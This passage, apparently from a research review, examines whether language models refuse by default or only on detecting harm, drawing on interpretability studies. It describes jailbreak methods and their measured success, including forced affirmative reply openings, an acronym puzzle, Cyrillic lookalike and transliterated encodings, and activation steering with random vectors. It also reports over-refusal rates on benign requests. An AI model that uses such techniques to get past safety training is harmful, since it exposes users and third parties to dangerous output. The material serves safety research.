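*Any-Depth Alignment* tested a stronger kind of break by giving models the beginning of a harmful reply and then inserting the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn. Without the inserted tokens, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text. With them, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. The paper also reports that as the reply gets longer, harmful and benign replies become easier to distinguish at the inserted tokens but harder to distinguish at the last ordinary token.

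If these tokens caused refusal regardless of content, inserting them would also interrupt benign replies. The study reports minimal over-refusal on benign tasks, which rules out that simple default. This result is still consistent with a default that benign content suppresses, because the benign replies had plenty of such content.

### How the default account could explain the acronym

A defender of the default account could argue that the puzzle suppressed refusal, because solving a word puzzle is usually acceptable. The instruction to answer immediately may have helped suppress it too. Once the model had finished the puzzle and started on the dangerous part, the benign signal would have faded and the default refusal would have returned.

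Lindsey and colleagues suspect that a failure of attention kept the model from connecting the bomb with the request for instructions. The attribution graphs leave out inactive features and the causes of attention, so they can't show whether that connection was merely weak or whether the puzzle's features blocked it.

Applied to the acronym, a newer method might show whether puzzle-related features lowered the relevant attention scores. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) break each attention score down into contributions from pairs of features, one at the token that receives information and one at the token that supplies it. Inhibition would still be hard to find, because they have no automatic way to pick out the important negative contributions.

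The puzzle alone is an unlikely explanation. In the original study, when the researchers replaced a word in the phrase with another that had the same initial, the model refused with high probability just after restating the request. The format and the hidden word were the same, so the format can't reliably suppress refusal once the model has recognised the request.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution graphs for 30 attack prompts on a Llama 2 chat model. Success was unrelated to how many features the attack weakened, but it correlated moderately (r = 0.46) with changes in the strongest paths through the graph. Only four attacks succeeded, which is very few for estimating a correlation. The researchers also compared each attack with a benign request, such as one about baking a cake, so the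 weakened features may have had nothing to do with refusal.

### Replies that begin affirmatively

Another jailbreak hides nothing. The attacker makes the assistant's reply begin with a few words of agreement, and the model continues from there. The model has already read the harmful request, so this attack tests whether recognising harm is enough to produce a refusal. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Alex Kwon measured refusals of harmful requests with and without such an opening:

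| Model | Ordinary reply | Forced affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 24% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 100% | 15% |

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a harm probe gave average scores of 0.975 to the requests the model complied with under attack, 0.966 to the requests it refused in the ordinary condition, and 0.055 to harmless requests. The attack could not have changed the scores, because the probe reads the last token of the prompt and the forced words come later. But the scores do show that the model had represented the harm strongly before it complied.

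With a weaker affirmative opening, Qwen refused 41 requests and complied with 29, and the probe's harm score helped predict which. A randomly chosen request that Qwen refused scored higher than a randomly chosen one it complied with 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% by chance. Recognising harm seems to make refusal more likely, but a strong affirmative opening outweighs this effect.

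Kwon then added a harm direction back at different points in the reply, covering the forced opening and the next 18 tokens:

| Where the direction was added | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| Whole reply | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| First position only | 9% |

The early part of the reply matters most. The forced words within it are essential, because adding the harm direction only to the tokens the model wrote itself restored at most 3% of refusals. But the effect isn't entirely specific to harm. In a similar test, the harm direction restored refusal on 48% of prompts and random directions of the same size on 14%, although one random direction reached 60%.

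### Continuation or active suppression

An affirmative opening could prevent refusal by activating something that suppresses it, or simply by making a compliant continuation more likely, as any text makes a matching continuation more likely. To investigate, Kwon stopped the early tokens of Qwen's reply from attending to the forced opening, and refusals rose from 3% to 24%. When Kwon instead removed an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, the refusal rate was only 1%.

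To check whether this result reflects suppression of refusal, Kwon repeated the test on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has had no safety training. Blocking attention to the opening cut the share of replies with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the matched control left it at 64%. In the 7B base model, the share fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% in the control. The opening sustains harmful text in much the same way even without safety-trained refusal to suppress, so the earlier result alone doesn't show suppression.

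Kwon concludes that the attack works mostly through ordinary continuation, with safety training adding a smaller effect. When blocking attention made the harmful continuation less likely, about eight times as much of the freed probability went to refusal words in the chat model as in the base model. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) supports a similar view with evidence that separate attention heads for continuation and safety compete.

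In the formula, p again stands for the pull to continue. This pull suppresses refusal only in the loose sense of making it less likely, and no component has to detect refusal and switch it off. The evidence comes mainly from small models. In the 7B chat model, blocking attention to the opening reduced harmful content but didn't reliably restore refusals.

### Why a benign state brought refusal back

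One of Kwon's controls seems at first to support the default account. At the start of the forced reply, Kwon replaced the model's activity with the average activity from the end of harmful prompts. Refusals rose to between 97% and 100%, depending on the layer, in both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini. Using the average from harmless prompts had the same effect, so the rise is not evidence that a harm signal restored refusal.

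Kwon's explanation is that either replacement disrupts the continuation. Both come from the end of a prompt, before the model has begun to reply, so inserting one removes much of the forced opening's influence on the reply. The model then responds roughly as it would have without the attack, and it refuses because it can still read the harmful request.

The test shows that refusal was available once the continuation broke, but not whether it came from the harmful request or from a standing default, because every request in the test was harmful. On the default account, the model could have refused because refusal was no longer suppressed. With h = 1, removing the pull to continue gives a score of 3 on the trigger account too.

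The control may even be weak evidence against refusal by default. If the activity from harmless prompts had carried the signal that normally suppresses refusal, inserting it should have kept refusals low. The evidence is weak because Kwon replaced the activity only at the start of the reply, and later computation could still use the harmful request.

A better comparison is to disrupt the reply to a harmless request. When Kwon did this with the attention test, refusals rose only from 0% to 4%. A model that refused whenever its continuation was disrupted would have refused many more. But the requests were ordinary, benign instructions, so the default account also predicts that the model would keep answering them.

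Kwon also found a more specific way to restore refusal, which was to add the difference between the model's average activity in ordinary refusals and in forced compliance. Adding this difference over the first half of the reply raised refusals from almost 0% to 74% on harmful requests that weren't used to calculate it. A random vector of the same size had no effect. On harmless requests with the forced opening, refusals rose only from 12% to 18%. Even a strong push towards refusal therefore worked much better on harmful requests, though benign content may have counteracted it.

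### When reasoning models decide

Reasoning models have longer to recognise harm before they answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested whether the decision to refuse comes before or during this reasoning. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt, each model wrote up to five separate chains of reasoning, then five answers from each chain.

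In all four models, the answers varied less within a reasoning chain than between chains. The variation would be the same if the request alone settled the outcome, so the reasoning influences refusal. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome was almost fixed once the reasoning was complete.

To find out when the outcome is settled, the researchers chose 32 prompts for each of two models, for which the outcome depended heavily on the reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model continue ten times from each point. In a Llama 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled whether the model refused. In gpt-oss-20b, this was settled more gradually. The difference may come from how the models learned to reason, but they also differ in size and safety training.

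Small changes to the first sentence could reverse the outcome in the distilled model. For one request about a crime, the model refused in all 15 trials when the opening described somebody asking how to commit it. Its compliance score averaged 0.98 out of 1 with a similar opening in which the model itself was trying to work out how the crime might be done. The same openings had similar effects in a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher.

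This resembles the acronym jailbreak, in which Claude didn't refuse until it had connected the dangerous subject with a request to explain it. The first opening presents a person making a harmful request, and the second only a problem to solve. But another opening phrased as a problem to solve mostly led to refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues also chose prompts near the boundary of refusal, where small changes are most likely to change the outcome.

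The written reasoning can also keep a refusal in place when researchers change the model's activity. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tried to reverse refusals by steering the same distilled Llama model. They succeeded in 39% of cases when they kept the original reasoning, in 70% when they removed it, and in 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. The new reasoning alone preserved 48% of the effect after steering ended. A refusal signal late in the reply may therefore come from the model's own earlier text rather than directly from the request.

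Recognition and refusal also happen at different times inside reasoning models. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, tracked both in six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Probes could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts throughout the reasoning. The researchers also measured how much more each layer's MLP raised the likelihood of refusal words, relative to compliance words, for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. This difference stayed small during the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.8 at the start of the answer.

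The jump doesn't necessarily mean that the models' choice between refusing and complying was settled at that point. The measure detects words that begin a refusal, which are of little use to a model until its answer is about to start. The subtraction also cancels any default tendency to refuse, as it does when researchers calculate a refusal direction. Using a different measure, Yin and colleagues found that the refusal signal fell at this point in some poorly aligned models.

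*What the Model Knows but Does Not Say* (2026) examines the same timing in medical language models, using verbal descriptions of their internal state at each token. While the model was still reading, the descriptions showed signs of concern about safety for 11 of 14 requests that it went on to refuse, six harmful requests that it went on to answer, and none of 20 benign requests. Signs of explicit refusal were largely absent during reading and appeared once the model began its answer. If the model refused by default from the first word of a chat, signs of refusal should have appeared earlier, but a default that starts only with the assistant's turn would fit these results.

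## Requests whose content the model cannot read

The two accounts differ most clearly when the model cannot recognise a request as either harmful or acceptable, because only the default account predicts a refusal. Researchers can approximate this case by changing the letters in a request until the model struggles to read it. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues did this to both harmful and benign requests, whereas studies of encoded attacks rarely alter benign ones.

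### Altered letters, with and without an announcement

The researchers took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 benign requests on matching themes, and gave them to four open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their main alteration was to replace some Latin letters with Cyrillic letters that look the same. A person would hardly notice the change, but the model receives different tokens, and about four times as many. The researchers also added a line before the request to announce the encoding, as in the attacks they were imitating.

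In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the benign ones. With the announcement and the altered letters, it refused 99% of both. Qwen2.5-7B kept much more of the distinction, refusing 91% of the altered harmful requests and 30% of the altered benign ones. In a separate set of runs, which gave slightly different figures, the researchers added a condition with the announcement but ordinary letters:

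| Model | Requests | Plain text | Announcement only | Announcement and altered letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful | 93% | 99% | 98% |
| | Benign | 10% | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful | 93% | 92% | 88% |
| | Benign | 11% | 12% | 33% |
| Tülu-3-8B | Harmful | 96% | 98% | 93% |
| | Benign | 16% | 46% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | Harmful | 37% | 60% | 91% |
| | Benign | 1% | 12% | 64% |

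Llama's results in the last column look like refusal by default. If the altered letters kept Llama from telling whether requests were harmful or harmless, then it refused every request it couldn't identify.

The announcement-only results are evidence against this. Llama refused 83% of benign requests when the announcement was present but every letter was intact, so the announcement accounts for 73 of the 89 points by which its refusals rose. The benign content was as readable as before, so on the default account it should have kept suppressing refusal. The announcement may itself trigger refusal by signaling an attack. Or Llama may have tried to decode text that needed no decoding and reported that it couldn't, which would be a can't-answer refusal. The rates alone don't show which happened. The announcement could also have weakened the benign features, which would fit the default account,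 but nobody has measured them.

For Qwen, the announcement made almost no difference. Altering the letters raised its refusals of benign requests by 21 points, but it still answered two-thirds of them. Mistral provides the strongest evidence for refusal by default, because altering the letters raised its refusals of benign requests from 12% to 64%. A general readiness to refuse can't explain this rise, since Mistral refused only 37% of harmful requests in plain text.

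### Whether the models could read the requests

The altered requests were still partly readable. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to decode and restate them, the models succeeded on 88% to 98% of the harmful ones and did about as well on the benign ones, except for Tülu, which succeeded on 78% of the benign ones. The models also retained some information about harm internally. The researchers trained a probe on plain requests and tested it on altered versions of different requests. Depending on the model, it scored a harmful request higher than a benign one 62% to 81% of the time, which is better than chance but worse than its performance on plain text. An earlier test had shown almost perfect separation, but the researchers withdrew that result because the test used altered versions of the probe's own training requests.

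A second alteration makes a fixed default harder to defend. It used the bold letters that Unicode provides for mathematics, which every model except Mistral could restate perfectly:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86% | 9% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 44% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% |

If an alteration only weakens the harm and benign features, the refusal rates for harmful and benign requests should both move towards the rate for a request with neither kind of feature, so that rate should lie between them. For Llama, the bold-letter results imply a rate between 41% and 59%, while the Cyrillic results imply about 99%. A single fixed rate can't explain both results, so something else about the Cyrillic test must be raising refusal. For Tülu, the bold-letter results imply a rate below 44%, which suggests that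 the model doesn't refuse by default.

Training also changes how readily a model refuses altered text. Tülu's developers released versions from three stages of post-training, all built on the same base model. When benign requests were altered with Cyrillic letters, the refusal rate fell from 79% after supervised fine-tuning to 61% after the next stage and 48% in the final model. For benign requests in plain text, it fell from 45% to 17% and then 16%. Zhang and colleagues link the plain-text drop to benign examples that the developers added to reduce over-refusal. If Tülu had something like a default of refusing, later training weakened it.

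### What counts as a refusal

Mistral couldn't restate any of the requests written in bold letters, and it apparently refused them all, harmful or benign. None of the four models could read two other encodings, one of them base64, and nearly all of their replies to both harmful and benign requests counted as refusals. To the models, these inputs come much closer to having neither harmful nor benign content, and the results seem to be what we would expect if models refuse by default.

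But the scoring makes this result almost inevitable. Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the judge and told it to count a reply as a refusal if the reply only repeated the request or was irrelevant. A model that can't read a request can hardly give a relevant answer. If it misreads the text and answers a different question, which is roughly what the trigger account predicts, the judge records a refusal.

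Such replies were common. The researchers had two other language models label a sample of 200 replies, and these models labeled 63% and 49% of the judge's refusals as repetitions or irrelevant text instead. Llama's results with Cyrillic letters are somewhat more reliable. Its refusal rates for harmful and benign requests stayed almost equal when replies that only repeated the encoded text were left out (11 harmful cases and 26 benign ones), though this check didn't remove irrelevant replies.

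A model may refuse unreadable text for reasons unrelated to safety. A reply that it cannot decode a message reflects a lack of information, and the can't-answer circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a plausible source of that reply.

### Harmful requests that models fail to recognise

Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, used a scoring scheme that separates refusals from irrelevant replies. The study gave ten open models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, 200 harmful requests in Arabic, Hindi and English. It then changed only how the requests were written, putting the Arabic and Hindi into Latin letters and replacing some English letters with digits. On average, the models replied as follows:

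| Form of the request | Refused | Off topic | On topic | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 93.2% | 1.2% | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Arabic in Latin letters | 25.4% | 64.2% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Hindi | 92.5% | 1.4% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 31.8% | 57.5% | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| English | 98.0% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| English with digits | 47.8% | 51.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B, which seemed to refuse everything in Cyrillic lookalikes, refused 91% of the requests in Arabic and 12% of the same requests in Latin letters. Different scoring could account for much of the contrast between the lookalike and Latin-letter results. Zhang and colleagues counted off-topic replies as refusals, and by that measure the average refusal rate for Arabic in Latin letters would be about 90% instead of 25%.

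When these models failed to recognise a harmful request, they usually wrote about something else and rarely gave dangerous help. Specific harmful content appeared in 1.0% of all 12,000 replies. The models also stopped refusing, which matters for the dispute between the accounts because a model that makes safety refusals by default until it recognises an acceptable request should have kept refusing.

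The default account can still hold only if the models misread the requests as harmless, and their off-topic replies suggest that they often did. In that case, the benign features were mistakenly active, and the models found the wrong kind of content in the input rather than none. It is also unclear how often the models refused because they couldn't answer, since the scoring defined refusal mainly in terms of safety and had no separate category for replies that the text made no sense. Some of those replies could have been counted as off-topic.

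Most of the models could work out what the requests meant when asked. Bin Safi showed them a rewritten request and four possible meanings, and read their choice from the probabilities of the answer letters so they could not refuse. Qwen3-4B chose correctly in 78.5% of trials for Arabic in Latin letters, where guessing would give 25%, yet it refused only 5% of those requests. Models that could handle the test refused only 18% of the requests whose meaning they could identify and 8% of the others.

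This weakens the Cyrillic study's assumption that high scores on a decoding test show the harm and benign features were active when the model refused. A model that can decode a request when told to may not decode it while writing an ordinary reply.

Bin Safi then asked five models to rewrite each request in its usual script and had each model answer its own rewritten version. Refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script. Gemma 3 4B refused 34% of requests in Hindi written in Latin letters before this step and 86% after it, compared with 100% for the original Hindi. Refusals rose more where the rewriting was more accurate. When a model turned a harmful word into a harmless phrase, it answered the harmless phrase. Llama 3.2 3B rewrote English with digits poorly, which lowered its refusals from 74% to 42%.

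The trigger account easily explains these results, since decoding lets the model recognise the harm and the model then refuses. Under the simple default formula, decoding a harmful request should not have increased refusal, unless it also corrected a misreading that had been suppressing refusal.

The refusals that survived rewriting don't all seem to work the same way. Bin Safi took refusal directions from the original scripts and ablated them while models processed rewritten requests they had recognised and refused. For Arabic in Latin letters, this removed 45% to 100% of the refusals in three Gemma models, so those refusals apparently used the ordinary mechanism. For English with digits, it removed 29% in Gemma 2 9B and none in Llama 3.2 3B. Other directions may support refusal of the English requests with digits, but the English direction was also fairly weak in Llama on plain English,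 where ablating it removed 22% to 30% of refusals.

### How much refusal depends on the chat template

Every chat prompt contains a template, even when the model cannot read the request inside it. If the template alone could produce a safety refusal, the model would be refusing by default in the strictest sense.

Gemma 4 E2B refused 65 of the 75 biology prompts in *BioRefusalAudit* with its chat template and none without it. Only 22 of the prompts were close to hazardous, while 30 concerned biology with both good and bad uses and 23 were benign. With the template, Gemma answered only 10 prompts, so it must have refused at least 13 of the benign ones. Two other small models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Phi-3-mini, refused 83% and 87% of the benign biology prompts, respectively.

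These prompts were readable, however, so their benign content should have suppressed a default refusal. To tell a default from a trigger that responds to biology in general, researchers could give Gemma benign prompts on unrelated subjects in the same template. The condition without the template can't separate the two, because the claim that models refuse by default applies only to chats.

The study also reports activity that looks like a default refusal being suppressed. On 82 of 100 benign biology prompts, a Gemma model complied even though supposed refusal features were active. But the researchers had selected those features statistically, and many of the top ones turned out to represent general technical vocabulary.

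The template could matter because a model gathers information about the request there. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that many chat models base their safety decisions too heavily on information collected at the template tokens between the request and the reply. Removing those tokens would then keep information about harm from triggering a refusal, so refusals would fall even if the template itself did not make the model more likely to refuse. By contrast, *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) starts from the view that a safety-trained model's tendency to refuse is largely independent of the surface template. It builds a method of restoring safety training on that view, but the method loses some effectiveness when the template changes.

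Describing the assistant in the prompt can make even a base model refuse far more often. According to a comment under *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had only the labels "User" and "Assistant". It refused all of them when the prompt also included the standing instructions of the chat model Vicuna, which describe a helpful and polite assistant. The instructions don't mention harm, but all the requests were harmful, so the instructions may only have made Pythia more responsive to harm. Some of its refusals were also incompetent.

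### Empty, incomplete and meaningless prompts

The cleanest test would put an empty message or a string of random characters inside the chat template. No published study appears to report how often chat models refuse such prompts.

*Do Stop Me Now* (2025) comes nearest to testing requests the model cannot read. It compared the probabilities that three small models gave to the first token of a reply. Among ordinary requests, the ones whose probabilities most resembled those for refusals were mainly requests that lacked the text they referred to, such as an instruction to translate "the sentence below" with no sentence below it. The study attributes this to missing context, not to safeguards. These requests still contain a recognisable and harmless task, so they are evidence only about refusals where the model can't answer, and even there the model may be reacting to the missing text rather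 than refusing by default.

Small errors in a request alter its content without removing it. *Can Typos Cause Harm?* (2026) found that typing mistakes and paraphrases in harmful requests made safety behaviour less stable in both directions, sometimes turning an unsafe answer into a refusal. These new refusals don't require models to refuse by default. They are compatible with the trigger account, in which models refuse only when they detect harm, because any small change could push a request near the detection threshold either way. If errors only hid harm, the trigger account would predict fewer refusals and no new ones.

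### Adding noise inside the model

Researchers can also disturb the model's activity directly. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random vectors to the activity of chat models as they processed 100 harmful requests. They tried 1,000 vectors per model, each half to three-quarters as long as a typical activity vector. The models complied with none of the requests without the vectors, but with them Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B did so 3.8% of the time. In more detailed tests with a single request, adding vectors to Llama's middle layers had the largest effect, and adding them to its late layers had much less.

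Random noise therefore removes some refusals. The trigger account explains this simply, because noise sometimes spoils the representation of harm before it can activate refusal. On the default account, the model refuses a harmful request because nothing in it suppresses refusal, and random noise is unlikely to add something that does. But noise could also damage whatever maintains a default refusal. The direction of the change doesn't help decide between the accounts either, because compliance started at zero and could only rise. The judge counted incoherent replies as safe, so noise may have removed more refusals than these figures suggest.

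Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama with sparse-autoencoder features, and the most effective ones represented harmless concepts such as verbs of possibility. Over all 100 requests, these features produced harmful replies at the same average rate as random vectors, 4.6%. Harmless content by itself evidently doesn't suppress refusal much more than noise does, but these results don't show what a feature representing an acceptable request would do.

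Adding noise while the model processes harmless requests would be a better test. If the model refuses by default unless benign features suppress the refusal, disrupting those features should make it refuse, whereas a model that refuses only when it detects harm should give confused answers. The random vectors in *Which Words a Model Fears* changed the refusal rate by at most 2 percentage points, which doesn't suggest a hidden default. But those vectors were only as large as the shift caused by alarming words, and may have been too small to disrupt the benign features.
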